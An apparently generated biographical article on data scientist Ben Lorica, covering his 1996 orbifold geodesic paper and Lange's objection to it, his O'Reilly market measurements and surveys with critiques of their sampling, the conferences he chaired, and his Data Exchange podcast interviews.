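# Ben Lorica: career and public work, from mathematics to Gradient Flow

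## Career outline and early work in mathematics and finance

Ben Lorica is a data scientist, writer and conference organiser who works on data systems and artificial intelligence. He began as a mathematician and published his research papers as Benjamin G. Lorica. After a doctorate in 1992 he taught at Californian universities, then moved into applied work in finance, marketing and internet companies. He later became chief data scientist at O'Reilly Media, a technology publisher that also ran large conferences. *Dr. Ben Lorica, O'Reilly Media, Inc*, a profile from December 2014, and *Ben Lorica*, an O'Reilly speaker biography for a conference in October 2019, both give him that title. He went on to found Gradient Flow, a publishing and research business that also produces his interview podcast, The Data Exchange.

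No source says when Lorica's university posts began or ended, or when he left teaching. The last firm evidence of his academic career is an address printed in September 1996. Anadiotis (2022), in *Trends in data and AI*, introduces him as a former chief data scientist at Databricks, a data-software company, while Gradient Flow's own page mentions a leading role there without a title. Neither source gives dates for his time at the company.

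### The academic record

Lorica's doctorate is the most certain part of this outline. According to *Benjamin Lorica*, his entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's database of mathematicians and their advisers, he earned it at the University of California, Santa Barbara, under John Douglas Moore, with a dissertation titled "Differential Geometry And Orbits In Mechanical Systems". Differential geometry uses calculus to study curved spaces, and an orbit is the path that a moving system traces out. Mathematicians can often treat the motion of a mechanical system as a path on a curved surface, so they can look for a repeating motion by looking for a special kind of loop.

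*The heat flow for subharmonic orbits* (Lorica, 1994) stayed close to that theme. A subharmonic orbit is a motion that repeats only after several cycles of the force driving it. A heat flow here is an equation that gradually smooths a trial path, much as heat evens out along a wire, so that the path may settle into a solution.

Lorica says he was an assistant professor at UC Davis and then founding chair of the department for statistics and mathematics at California State University, Monterey Bay. He also says he was a visiting member at the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute in Berkeley and taught at UC Santa Barbara and the University of the Philippines. He gives no dates for these positions, and his own account is the only evidence for most of them.

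A paper Lorica published in 1996 gives his address as the Institute for Mathematical Sciences and Applications at Monterey Bay, which is independent evidence that he worked at the university, though not that he chaired or founded a department. The evidence for Davis is only suggestive. The acknowledgments in the same paper include a "J. Hass", and the fall 1994 newsletter of the UC Davis Department of Mathematics lists Joel Hass among its professors. But mathematicians often thank colleagues at other universities, and Lorica's name does not appear in the newsletter, though nothing contradicts his account.

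### The 1996 theorem

Lorica's best-documented piece of mathematics is *The closed geodesic problem for compact Riemannian 2-orbifolds* (1996), written with Joseph Borzellino, who was then at UCLA. They set out to prove that every surface of a certain kind has a closed geodesic, a type of loop.

A geodesic is a path that takes the shortest route between any two of its points that are close together. On a sphere, the geodesics are arcs of great circles. A closed geodesic, such as the equator, returns to its starting point heading in its original direction. It is like a rubber band at rest on a frictionless surface.

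A 2-orbifold here is a surface that may have cone points. You can make a cone point of order *n* by cutting a disc into *n* equal wedges, keeping one and gluing its two straight edges together. Order 2 gives a tip with 180 degrees of surface around it, and order 3 gives 120 degrees. A sphere with one such tip is a teardrop, and a sphere with two is a football (the American kind). The rest of the surface is smooth but can be arbitrarily lumpy.

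The theorem is that every compact 2-orbifold whose underlying surface has no edge has at least one closed geodesic. "Compact" means roughly that the surface is finite in extent and has no points missing. Lyusternik and Fet had long before proved the corresponding result for smooth surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts, so the only difficulty is the cone points. A path over the tip of a cone can always be shortened by going around the side, so under the paper's definition a closed geodesic must miss every cone point.

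The method is to take a loop and keep shortening it:

1. Divide the loop into equal arcs, each so short that only one shortest path joins its ends.
2. Replace every arc by that shortest path, which turns the loop into a polygon no longer than the original.
3. Join the midpoints of neighbouring sides by shortest paths, and start again.

The length never increases, and on a smooth compact surface some sequence of these polygons converges to a closed geodesic, unless the loop shrinks to a point. Cone points add a second problem. The distance within which shortest paths are unique falls to zero as one approaches a tip, so no single arc length is short enough everywhere.

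Borzellino and Lorica dealt with the second problem by cutting out a disc of radius δ around each cone point, shortening loops in what remained, and then letting δ go to zero. To prevent shrinkage, they chose loops that cannot slip off. On a sphere with three or more cone points, they used a figure-eight loop that runs clockwise round one cone point and anticlockwise round another. On teardrops and footballs, they swept a family of circles from one end of the surface to the other and looked for the sweep whose highest-energy loop had the least energy possible. That loop is a geodesic of the cut surface. Surfaces other than the sphere, such as a torus, need no cutting, because the shortest loop that winds round the hole in a given way cannot touch a cone point. If it did, a detour would make it shorter.

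The remaining step was to show that the loops on the cut sphere do not end up on a cone point when the discs vanish. The paper argued that a loop could form a corner at a cone point in the limit only if it bent more and more sharply beforehand, which a locally shortest curve cannot do.

### Lange's objection and what followed

Twenty-two years later, Christian Lange objected to this last step in *On the existence of closed geodesics on 2-orbifolds* (2018), published in the same journal. His example is a plane that is flat except for two cone points of 180 degrees. The shortest curves that enclose a small disc around each point converge to the straight segment between the two points as the discs shrink.

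An endlessly tall envelope, sealed along the bottom and open at the top, illustrates this. Each bottom corner has a right angle of paper in front and another behind, 180 degrees in all. The paper is flat everywhere else, since folds leave distances along it unchanged. A band around the envelope at height δ stays just outside a disc of radius δ centred on each corner. As δ falls to zero, the band slides down to the bottom edge, where it runs once across the front and once across the back. The band is straight and has the same length at every height above zero, yet the limit turns back on itself at both corners. So a corner can appear in the limit without any sharp bending on the way, which the 1996 argument had ruled out.

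This objection weakens the proof more than the theorem. The envelope is infinite, so the theorem does not apply to it, and the bands higher up are closed geodesics that miss both corners anyway. The objection also does not affect the argument for the torus and similar surfaces, because that argument does not involve cutting out discs.

Lange later proved a good deal using a different definition of "geodesic". A cone is a smooth disc folded up by rotations, and Lange counts a path as a geodesic if, near each of its points, it comes from a geodesic on the unfolded surface. Such a path may run into a cone point, where it turns straight back if the point's order is even and continues straight on if the order is odd. The doubled segment at the bottom of the envelope is a closed geodesic for Lange but not for Borzellino and Lorica, who had noted that both definitions were in use and were not equivalent.

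In this broader sense, Lange proved that every compact 2-orbifold has infinitely many closed geodesics. This is many more than the 1996 paper claimed, but these geodesics may pass through cone points. For spheres with at most two cone points, he also proved that at least one closed geodesic avoids them, which gives a new proof of the original claim for teardrops and footballs. He sketched an argument for spheres with four or more cone points, all of order at least 3. But he wrote that for a sphere with three cone points of order 2, there did not seem to be a rigorous proof that even one closed geodesic avoids them.

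Later papers narrow down when a loop can meet a cone point. Ma (2020), in *Curve shortening flow on Riemann surfaces with possible ambient conic singularities*, studied a continuous version of the shortening process and proved that a loop that does not cross itself cannot touch a cone point of 180 degrees or less while it is still moving. It could therefore touch one only in the limit after infinite time. Fujihara, Kajigaya and Wood (2026), in *Convergence of cohomogeneity-one Lagrangian mean curvature flow in positive Kähler-Einstein manifolds*, showed that if such a flow goes on forever, its limiting loops never pass through a cone point of order 3 or more. If a limiting loop meets a cone point of order 2, it runs back and forth along a geodesic between order-2 points, as the band does at the bottom of the envelope. They could exclude this in their application because their loops always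 enclose the same area and a doubled segment encloses none. Ordinary shortening on an arbitrary surface does not preserve area, so their argument does not cover Lange's unproved case.

In *Bounding Shortest Closed Geodesics with Diameter on compact 2-dimensional Orbifolds*, Chen (2024) shows that the shortest closed geodesic on any orbifold shaped like a sphere is at most four times as long as the diameter, the greatest distance between two points. Chen uses the broader definition, so this bound does not help with avoiding cone points.

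### From mathematics to markets

According to Anadiotis, Lorica left teaching after years of applied mathematics and statistics because he wanted work with more practical consequences. Nobody yet spoke of "data science", and his "exit strategy" was to become a quant, someone who builds mathematical models for financial firms. In the 1994 Davis newsletter, Hass told alumni that Wall Street was hiring mathematicians to work on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, and that unemployment among new PhDs was at a record high nationwide. The weak job market may have contributed to Lorica's decision, though Anadiotis gives a different reason.

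"Attribute relative importance computation in conjoint analysis" is the one surviving paper from Lorica's turn towards applied work. It is listed under June 1999 in *Benjamin G. Lorica* on the MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, but may well be older. The same listing puts his 1994 paper in 1995 and his September 1996 paper in 1997, so these are probably the dates of indexing.

Conjoint analysis is a way for market researchers to find out what buyers care about without asking them directly. People see descriptions of a product that differ in several attributes at once, say price, brand and battery life, and they rank or rate each description as a whole. A statistical model then works out how much each level of each attribute contributed to the answers. That contribution is the level's part-worth. The textbook measure of an attribute's importance starts from its range, the gap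 between its best and worst part-worths:

importance of an attribute = its range ÷ the sum of all the ranges

If price has a range of 2.0, brand 1.2 and battery life 0.8, the ranges add up to 4.0 and the importances are 50%, 30% and 20%. QuestionPro's *Conjoint Analysis*, a help page from a survey-software company, cautions that these percentages are relative and hold only within one study. Testing a wider spread of prices will usually make price look more important and the other attributes less important.

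A subtler weakness, already known in the early 1980s, is that an attribute's importance can depend on how many levels the researcher gives it. *Comparing Derived Importance Weights Across Attributes*, an article in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, discusses a warning about this from Currim, Weinberg and Wittink. Suppose someone ranks the six combinations of a three-level attribute and a two-level one, the best combination gets 6 points and the worst gets 1, and each level's average points are treated as its part-worth. If she puts the two-level attribute first and uses the other only to break ties, the ranges are 3 and 2, so the attribute she cares less about gets 40% of the importance. If her priorities are reversed, the ranges are 4 and 1, and the lesser attribute gets 20%. Judging by its title, Lorica's paper concerns the general problem of computing importance, but the title alone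 doesn't show whether he defended the textbook formula, corrected it or proposed another.

His jobs from this period are known only by type. O'Reilly's *Ben Lorica*, a biography for a conference in March 2019, mentions "stints with an investment management company, internet startups, and financial services". It says he had applied statistics and machine learning in direct marketing, consumer and market research, targeted advertising, text mining and financial engineering. Financial engineering is the closest match in the biography to a quant's work. The same wording appears in the 2014 profile and in EM360's interview with him, *How to make data and AI work*, so the three are effectively one source and their agreement adds little evidence. None of them names an employer or gives a year for any job before O'Reilly.

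## Market measurements and industry surveys

Lorica was working for O'Reilly Media by 1 May 2009, when the technology site ReadWriteWeb published *Fastest Growing Category in Apple's App Store* (Lardinois, 2009), which summarised figures by "O'Reilly's Ben Lorica". Lorica says a Chilean newspaper had cited his work on Facebook a year earlier. His first title at O'Reilly is unclear. *Dr. Ben Lorica, O’Reilly Media, Inc* gives him the title of director of content strategy for data as well as chief data scientist.

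The double title helps to explain why O'Reilly, a publisher, wanted a data scientist. The company sold books, training and conferences about technology, so it had to guess early what people would want to learn next. Its founder, Tim O'Reilly, looked for outside data to compare with book sales, hoping to predict which subjects would grow. The company also sold research. In March 2008 it was charging $149 for a report by the social psychologist Shelly Farnham on Facebook as a platform for applications.

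### Counting apps and users

A post from August 2008, when Apple's App Store was just over a month old, shows the method most fully. The copy on MacSurfer, an Apple news aggregator, has no byline, so Lorica's authorship is an inference from the subject and his later work on the same store. The post used three weeks of listings from the US store, with Apple's popularity rankings as a rough stand-in for sales because Apple did not publish sales figures.

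The store held just over 1,800 apps, about double the number three weeks earlier. Games were the largest category, with about 500 apps, but they had grown by only 87%, so their share of the store had fallen.

Paid apps cost about $5.50 on average, but a single $449 app had pushed the finance category's average above $22. The post excluded the top and bottom 1% of prices to limit the effect of such outliers, which lowered the overall average to about $5.20.

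In August 2008, more than 150 of the apps were books, and none was in the Top 100. By the following May, Lorica found that books were the fastest-growing category, up 285% in three months. Lardinois attributed this mostly to packaging, since a vendor could release every text as a separate app. The typical ebook vendor had almost 18 apps on sale, compared with 2.3 for a game developer. The growth therefore largely reflects how vendors sold books and is weak evidence of how many people were reading on their phones.

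Lorica's 2009 figures on bestsellers are more informative because they use the rankings as well as the listings. Only 6.3% of sellers of paid apps had ever had an app on Apple's "Top Paid Apps" list, and about 80% of those had placed only one, so roughly one seller in 80 had more than one hit. Apps stayed on the list for 13 days on average. Just 27 sellers accounted for 28% of the games that had appeared on it. But the rankings gave only an order, so a developer couldn't tell from them whether the app in tenth place earned half as much as the app in first place or a hundredth as much.

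Lorica's total of about 40,000 apps is reasonably close to another count from the time. Six days after Lardinois's report, Elmer-DeWitt (2009), in *iPhone App Store*, counted 38,075 apps available for download and wrote that submissions had passed 40,000 in late April.

Facebook was harder to measure because the results depended on users' locations. StartupArabia reported figures for August 2009 from O'Reilly Research, without crediting any individual. According to these figures, 8.3% of Facebook's active users were in the Middle East and North Africa, including 1.82 million in Egypt and 920,000 in Saudi Arabia. Users had entered their own age and sex, while their location came from IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. One reader objected that Syrians reached Facebook through Saudi proxies, which are intermediary computers that hide a user's real location. If so,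 the method had counted Syrians as Saudis, and a larger sample would not have corrected the error.

Lorica also worked on Twitter's list of suggested accounts. He says The Guardian and the Associated Press cited him on the subject in 2009.

### The O'Reilly surveys

O'Reilly used surveys to learn how companies were using the products on the market and what was holding them back, which listings and rankings could not show. In 2018 Lorica and Paco Nathan, another data scientist, ran three surveys of businesses, on machine learning, data infrastructure and AI adoption. Earlier that year, O'Reilly had published a survey on deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. In that survey, 54% of respondents expected AI to play a big or essential role in their organisation (O'Reilly, 2018).

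The machine-learning survey was the largest. O'Reilly's *O’Reilly Survey* (2018), a press release of 7 August, reported more than 11,000 respondents across North America, Europe and Asia. Nathan later explained that the marketing department had meant to survey 300 people who had attended a data conference, but sent the questionnaire to 15,000 by mistake and got 11,400 replies. That would be a response rate of 76%, which is implausibly high for an online questionnaire. Perhaps one of the numbers is wrong, or people passed the link on.

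O'Reilly's machine learning adoption survey covered how long companies had been using models in production, who built the models, who set priorities and how the companies judged success. Lorica and Nathan reported in *5 findings from O’Reilly’s machine learning adoption survey companies should know* (2018) that 51% of respondents relied on in-house data science teams to build models. Only a low single-digit percentage used cloud companies' AutoML services, which automate much of model building.

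They also asked what companies checked their models for besides accuracy. Overall, 40% of respondents said their organisations checked for fairness and bias, and 43% for privacy. At companies with extensive experience of machine learning, the figures were 54% and 53%. The overall figures include those experienced companies, so the figures for the rest must be below 40% and 43%.

Lorica told BigDATAwire (2018) that companies discover these concerns as they start to put machine learning into production. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the survey compared different companies at one moment rather than following the same companies as they gained experience. Experienced companies may also be larger or more heavily regulated, and either could explain the extra checks.

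### Who answers a survey

Lorica and Nathan wrote that they had surveyed O'Reilly's own audience. The sample was self-selected, and people who follow a technology publisher are more likely than most to work somewhere that uses machine learning. Those with something to report are also more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 100 firms out of 1,000 use some tool, and that 40% of the users answer a survey but only 10% of the non-users do. The survey gets 40 replies from users and 90 from non-users, so about 31% of respondents are users, when the true figure is 10%. In general, if a share *p* of firms use the tool and users are *r* times as likely to answer, then

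users' share of respondents = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

The formula does not include the number of people surveyed, so 11,000 replies would still give an answer of about 31%, though it would look more precise. Lorica said in TechTarget's *O'Reilly machine learning survey* that the level of adoption had surprised him and his colleagues, and the sample was probably at least part of the reason.

Comparisons between groups of respondents are often more reliable than the percentages themselves. Suppose 10% of small firms and 30% of large ones use a tool, and users in both groups are four times as likely to answer as non-users. The survey will show 31% and 63%. Both figures and the gap between them are much too large, but large firms still correctly rank higher. This depends on the bias being similar in the two groups. If users were eight times as likely to answer in small firms but only twice as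 likely in large ones, the survey would show 47% and 46%, hiding the real difference.

O'Reilly's publicity sometimes went beyond what such samples can support. *New O’Reilly Report Explores Tools and Best Practices for Advanced Analytics* (2019), which announced the data-infrastructure survey, stated that 58% of "today's companies" were building or evaluating data science platforms and that 85% of companies already had data infrastructure in the cloud. In the same release, Lorica said the research showed that a majority of companies understood the need to invest in foundations first. These findings describe O'Reilly's respondents, who may fairly represent companies that send people to data conferences, but hardly companies in general.

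### Obstacles to AI, and the follow-up surveys

The AI adoption survey led to Lorica and Nathan's 29-page report, *AI Adoption in the Enterprise*, in February 2019. In a companion article, *Three surveys of AI adoption reveal key advice from more mature practices*, they acknowledged that the survey "drew from the initiated", since 81% of respondents worked for organisations that already used AI. That 81% included organisations that were only evaluating AI. Alsop (2020), in *85% of organisations are evaluating or using artificial intelligence in production*, split the 2019 figures into 27% with "mature" adoption and 54% still evaluating AI, which add up to the same total. Neither the companion article nor Nathan's account gives the number of respondents.

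MacTech's *Lack of data, skilled experts remain a hurdle in AI adoption* (2019) reports that company culture was the main obstacle for 23% of respondents and difficulty finding uses for AI was the main obstacle for 17%. Lack of data and lack of skilled people were the other leading answers. Nathan describes these as each respondent's main bottleneck, so some of the other 83% may also have had trouble finding uses. He noticed that less experienced organisations in the sample tended to get stuck on culture and use cases, while shortages of data and staff troubled experienced ones as well.

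He concluded more broadly that the leaders were pulling away from the laggards "at an accelerating rate", citing the 43% of mature organisations that planned to spend at least a fifth of their 2019 IT budget on machine learning. Lorica similarly predicted in Information Age that the gap would only widen. Heavy spending by the leaders makes this plausible, but showing that the gap was growing, let alone accelerating, would take measurements at several dates rather than one survey of budgets.

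Lorica and Nathan's comparison of AutoML figures from two dates is misleading because it sets current use against intentions. In the machine-learning survey, a single-digit percentage of companies already used cloud AutoML services. About six months later, 43% of respondents planned to adopt AutoML within a year. Lorica and Nathan read this as a large shift in strategy, but much of the increase could come from the change of question.

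Deamer (2019), in *Report shows security and privacy blind spots in AI development*, reported that 73% of respondents to the later survey did not check for security vulnerabilities while building models, 59% did not consider fairness, bias or ethics, and only 35% checked for privacy problems. This implies that about 41% did consider fairness, almost exactly the 2018 figure, while privacy checks were 8 points lower than in 2018. That difference is too small to call a decline, because the two surveys used different samples and wording.

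*AI adoption in the enterprise 2020* (2020) reports that O'Reilly repeated its AI adoption survey in December 2019 and received 1,388 responses. More than half of the respondents counted as mature, up from 27%. Part of that rise may be due to a change in definition. Nathan gives "5+ years" in production as the meaning of "mature" in the 2018 surveys, but acknowledges that the exact wording differed between them. According to Alsop, any organisation using AI for analysis or in production qualified as mature in the 2020 report. The share of organisations either using or evaluating AI, which does not depend on the definition of "mature", rose only from 81% to 85%.

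The next edition drew 3,574 complete responses, a larger turnout after similar promotion. O'Reilly's *AI Adoption in the Enterprise 2021* (2021) took this as a sign that more people were working with AI, though it might equally have meant that more people were curious about it. Company culture, the biggest obstacle to adoption in earlier years, had dropped to fourth place.

### The 2025 AI governance survey

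After O'Reilly, Lorica continued this kind of work at Gradient Flow, with surveys on language technology in 2020 and on AI in healthcare in 2021. Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) covers the rules, roles and checks by which organisations control how they build and use AI. Pacific AI, which sells AI governance to healthcare organisations, sponsored the survey.

The survey ran online from 14 February to 29 May 2025 and had 351 respondents. Pacific AI, which sponsored it, gives the dates as April and May in its press release *2025 AI Governance Survey Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). Gradient Flow recruited people through its own newsletter, Pacific AI's newsletter, industry partners and online advertising. Readers of a governance company's newsletter probably think about governance more than most people, so the sample is likely to make companies look better prepared than they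 are. About 91% of respondents worked for organisations with operations in the United States, and 43% were technical leaders, from engineering managers to executives.

Only 30% of the organisations had generative AI in production, and 13% had more than one such system. Another 61% were experimenting or evaluating. Gradient Flow then set aside the respondents whose organisations had no active interest in generative AI and based the rest of its analysis on the remaining 316. Their answers differed a good deal by size of company:

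| Does the organisation have… | Small (up to 500 staff) | Medium (501–5,000) | Large (over 5,000) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a policy on AI use | 55% | 81% | 77% | 75% |
| a role or office for AI governance | 36% | 64% | 62% | 59% |
| annual training on safe AI | 41% | 79% | 59% | 65% |
| a playbook for AI incidents | 36% | 62% | 51% | 54% |
| a process for following new regulations | 51% | 70% | 72% | 68% |

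Small companies trail on every measure. With roughly 80 to 110 small companies and about 90 large ones, a gap of up to about 15 points between the two groups could be chance, even in a random sample. The gap on incident playbooks is right at that limit, and the others exceed it. It also makes sense that a firm of 50 people would manage without a governance office. Apart from training, the differences between medium and large companies are mostly too small to mean much.

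The percentages themselves deserve less trust, partly because of who answered and partly because every line in the table comes from a yes-or-no question. Gradient Flow warns that a "yes" does not indicate quality. When asked about specific governance practices, only 22% of respondents reported regular AI literacy training, although 65% had said that their organisation trained staff every year. Among technical leaders, the two figures were 8% and 62%. "AI literacy" could mean something broader than safe use, but a gap that wide suggests that many respondents said yes when the training was minimal.

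Gradient Flow calls it a "blind spot" that only 48% of organisations monitor their AI systems in production for accuracy, drift (a gradual loss of fit between a model and its data) and misuse. That is about 152 of 316 organisations, but only about 105 of the original 351 had generative AI in production, so some presumably monitored older kinds of AI. Many of those that did no monitoring may have had nothing to monitor yet. The figure for small companies is uncertain because Gradient Flow gives it as 9% in its key findings and 29% in its conclusion.

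Forty-five percent of respondents said pressure to get products to market quickly held governance back, compared with 34% who chose lack of budget and 33% who chose lack of knowledge. Among technical leaders, 56% chose speed. This is probably the most useful result in the survey, because the people most directly responsible for shipping products were the most likely to name the pressure to ship. Gradient Flow goes further in its conclusion, writing that nearly half "admit to prioritizing speed over safety", although respondents had only identified an obstacle in their organisations.

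Gradient Flow also concludes that the most successful organisations, meaning those with several systems in production, have built monitoring and risk assessment into their engineering, and that automated governance checks can speed up deployment. These claims, if true, would benefit a company that sells governance. But Gradient Flow reports no separate governance results for those organisations, which would number only about 46, and the survey did not measure deployment speed.

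## Conferences and podcast interviews

O'Reilly sent its surveys partly to people who had attended its data conferences, where Lorica, as a program chair, had chosen much of what they heard. A program chair, usually working with co-chairs, decides which subjects get a track (a series of related sessions), which talks go into it, and who gives the keynotes (short talks to the whole audience). Sponsors pay for some slots, which the chairs don't control.

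TWIML AI's June 2017 podcast episode *Global AI Trends with Ben Lorica* introduces him as program director of the Strata Data and O'Reilly AI conferences, responsible for the content of seven major conferences a year.

### Three conferences and their partners

Strata began before Lorica became its chair. According to the events listing Gary's Guide, O'Reilly and the data-software company Cloudera merged their two big-data conferences into Strata + Hadoop World in 2012. Hadoop is open-source software for storing and processing data across many machines. The conference later became Strata Data.

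Its founding chair was Edd Wilder-James, according to his biography in O'Reilly's *About TensorFlow World* (2019). No source gives the date of Lorica's appointment, but he held the post by June 2017, when the O'Reilly Artificial Intelligence Conference was also running. TensorFlow World followed in October 2019, organised by O'Reilly and the team behind TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine learning software.

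| Conference | Dates in 2019 | Lorica's co-chairs | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strata Data, San Francisco | 25–28 March | Doug Cutting (Cloudera), Alistair Croll | Cloudera |
| O'Reilly AI, New York | 15–18 April | Roger Chen (Computable), Alexis Crowell Helzer (Intel) | Intel |
| O'Reilly AI, September | 9–12 September | Roger Chen, Julie Shin Choi (Intel) | Intel |
| TensorFlow World | 28–31 October | Edd Wilder-James (Google) | Google's TensorFlow team |

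At all four events, one co-chair worked for the partner. Intel's role is the least explicit, but its AI division comes first in O'Reilly's (2019) list of sponsors for the September conference, ahead of O'Reilly itself. There were good reasons to choose these co-chairs. Cutting, for example, had founded Hadoop. But they also had an interest in which tools the programme favoured, and O'Reilly openly told companies that TensorFlow World was a place to launch products and "engage decision makers".

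### Strata in March 2019

O'Reilly's *Strata Data Conference 2019* (2019) gives some idea of how the chairs balanced the San Francisco programme. Apart from tutorials and an awards announcement, it lists 152 recorded talks, grouped by subject. Data engineering had the most, with 42 talks on subjects such as running data pipelines at Netflix, Lyft and Uber. Data science and machine learning had 30.

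Only 10 talks came under ethics or law. Eight belonged to a one-day ethics summit led by Croll, Tim O'Reilly and the analyst Susan Etlinger, so Lorica probably deserves less credit for them than his co-chair. Other relevant talks were scattered through the programme, including one by Sharad Goel of Stanford on measuring fairness and two on federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place. Judging by titles, about 20 talks, or 13%, dealt with ethics, privacy or security, and sponsors paid for 19 talks.

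These counts are approximate. O'Reilly's description of the recordings names several ethics speakers, such as Rumman Chowdhury of Accenture, who are not in the list of talks, so the event probably covered ethics more than the recordings do.

Security was much more prominent in the keynotes than in the other talks. Three of the 12 keynotes covered it, with David Sanger of The New York Times speaking on cyberconflict, the author Peter Singer on cyberthreats and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser on AI and cryptography. Only two of the other 140 talks were plainly about security, one on malicious internet traffic and one on protecting data in containers, which are isolated packages of software.

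The influence of Cloudera, the partner, also shows mostly in the keynotes. Its staff gave two of the 12 and sponsors gave three, so five came from companies with a commercial stake in the event. Outside the keynotes, Cloudera's staff gave or shared only six of the 140 talks.

O'Reilly's publicity made the programme sound newer than it was. In February, O'Reilly (2019) announced that the chairs had added sessions and tracks on the latest trends, "including security, ubiquitous computing, collaboration, reproducibility". Lorica had already used the same list in O'Reilly's *Conference Explores Data-Driven Business Innovation* to promote the previous September's Strata in New York. Security eventually got more room. The recordings O'Reilly (2019) sold from New York a year later include groups of sessions on "Security and Privacy" and on "Data Law and Ethics".

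Lorica's description of the Strata awards is a clearer case of overstatement. He said that the winners and finalists "represent where the industry and data science are headed", but O'Reilly had invited entries only from sponsors and exhibitors, so other companies, universities and open-source projects could not win, however important their work was.

### How the conferences ended

On 3 March 2020, less than two weeks before the first Strata of the year, O'Reilly's president, Laura Baldwin, called it off because of COVID-19. She moved registrations and sponsorships to the New York event planned for September (Baldwin, 2020, *Postponing Strata Data & AI San Jose*).

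That event did not take place in person either. In *O'Reilly's events business*, Baldwin announced that the company was cancelling all future in-person conferences and closing that part of the business. Nieman Lab's *Archives* (2020) lists the news under 25 March. Baldwin said the company made the decision because it could not plan without knowing when the emergency would end, and because large technology vendors were moving their own events online. O'Reilly had just run an online version of Strata for more than 4,600 participants, which must have made the decision easier. Business Insider reported that the company laid off 75 of its roughly 500 employees, most of them from the conferences team.

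Lorica had probably left by then. He was still O'Reilly's chief data scientist on 31 October 2019, when he opened the second day of keynotes at TensorFlow World, as O'Reilly's *Thursday keynote welcome* (2019) shows. In February 2020 the podcast Software Engineering Daily interviewed him for an episode called "The Data Exchange with Ben Lorica". Its introduction refers to his O'Reilly podcast in the past tense and to The Data Exchange as his current one. He had therefore changed podcasts before the conferences closed, so the closure can't have been the reason. He may still have been doing other work for O'Reilly.

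### From the O'Reilly Data Show to The Data Exchange

The earlier podcast was the O'Reilly Data Show, a series of informal conversations with researchers, practitioners and writers. Lorica hosted 136 episodes over five years, one every two weeks, according to Gradient Flow's *Data Exchange*. The figure is his own but plausible, since 136 fortnights is a little over five years. The 16 episodes he published between 14 March and 10 October 2019 were also two weeks apart on average. They covered practical matters such as labelling training data, tracing where data came from and detecting whether two records describe the same person.

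The Data Exchange began in 2019 and kept the conversational format, but it comes out weekly. Directories list different episode totals, mainly because the totals date from different times. The podcast had 326 episodes on 15 January 2026 and 348 on 28 May, and its episode list shows the 22 episodes added between those dates.

The podcast's host page lists a later total of 371 episodes. The newest is an interview with Joel Hron of Thomson Reuters about the company's decision to build its own AI model. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) gave the company's account of that model on 24 August. At the pace of the first half of the year, the podcast would have reached 371 episodes around mid-October.

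From January to May 2026, Lorica published 21 interviews, each between half an hour and an hour long. He also recorded four discussions of current events with the venture investor Evangelos Simoudis. Thirteen of the interviews were with company founders, and seven others were with people from suppliers of AI or data technology, such as Databricks and the cloud company CoreWeave. The remaining interview was with Mikio Braun of the fashion retailer Zalando, who talked about using coding agents for data science.

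Some of Lorica's podcast guests had spoken at his events years earlier. Arun Kumar of UC San Diego spoke at Strata in March 2019 on speeding up machine learning over joined tables. He was a podcast guest in April 2026, by then also co-founder of RapidFire AI. Piero Molino presented a deep-learning toolbox for Uber at the same Strata and later came on the podcast as head of a games studio.

### An interview on mathematical reasoning

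The episode closest to Lorica's training in mathematics is his 32-minute conversation with Tudor Achim, published on 16 April 2026. Achim co-founded Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics. Lorica describes the episode, *Building Mathematical Superintelligence*, as a discussion of AI's fast progress in mathematical reasoning and what it would take to build "mathematical superintelligence", Harmonic's own phrase. His description doesn't include the questions or answers, but Harmonic's main claims are on record elsewhere.

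The mathematics institute SLMath, in its notice of a talk, credits Harmonic's system, Aristotle, with a gold-medal-equivalent performance on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Aristotle combines two kinds of reasoning:

1. An informal part works much as a person would, suggesting lemmas, which are smaller results that might lead to the full proof.
2. The system translates those lemmas into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.
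3. A search program looks for proofs in Lean. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects it.

The Olympiad result is good evidence because Harmonic did not write the problems. Summation's *Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim on mathematical superintelligence, why math is harder* makes the broader claim that the model Aristotle "eliminates hallucinations" (confident false statements) by reasoning in Lean instead of ordinary language. It is the page for a podcast that Achim and his co-founder had recorded the month before.

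This is nearly true for proofs. Lean would have rejected the step in Lorica's 1996 proof that Lange objected to much later.

But Lean checks only the statement it receives. If someone asked an AI system to prove the 1996 result and the system translated the question using Lange's broader definition of a closed geodesic, Lean could approve a proof of the wrong theorem, and the case that Lange left open would look settled. The same gap exists between a program's written specification and what its users want. So the promise to eliminate hallucinations covers the proof, but not the translation or an English summary of the result.

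Achim also gave other interviews around this time. Lorica's interview, from April 2026, followed The Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence* in February and *Summation* in March, and all three present the same company's account.

### What interviews catch early and what they miss

Interviews can cover new developments faster than surveys. On 26 February 2026, The Data Exchange published a conversation about the security of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that had suddenly become popular. The 2025 governance survey, by comparison, took three and a half months just to collect its answers. Guests can also raise problems that a survey's writers might not have thought to ask about. In January, Lior Gavish of the monitoring company Monte Carlo explained why the usual tools fall short for AI agents, a problem many companies had not yet encountered.

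Gavish's company also sells monitoring, and a weakness of the format is that guests can have a commercial interest in what they recommend. Ben Luria of Hirundo discussed the "emerging necessity" of machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model and is what Hirundo offers. Sudip Roy of Adaption Labs argued that waiting for the next frontier model is usually the wrong bet. That may well be good advice, but Adaption Labs adapts existing models and needs customers to believe it.

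Founders are good sources on whether a problem exists, since they have often met it in an earlier job and have customers who pay to solve it, but they are poor judges of how common it is. All of a monitoring company's customers have a monitoring problem, so the founder's view of the market is biased in the same way as a self-selected sample and draws on far fewer people. Interviews with founders also leave out the customers who tried a product and dropped it, and the companies that found a cheaper workaround.

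Lorica does make room for doubt. In 2025 he talked with Simoudis in *Beyond the Agent Hype* about the gap between the publicity for AI agents and their actual use in companies, drawing on a conference whose programme he chairs. His panel "The Truth About Agents in Production", released that December, was less independent than its title suggests, because all four panellists came from companies that supply AI models or tools for building with them. Inviting more guests like Braun, who have to make other people's products work, would help more than asking founders tougher questions.

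### Current conference posts

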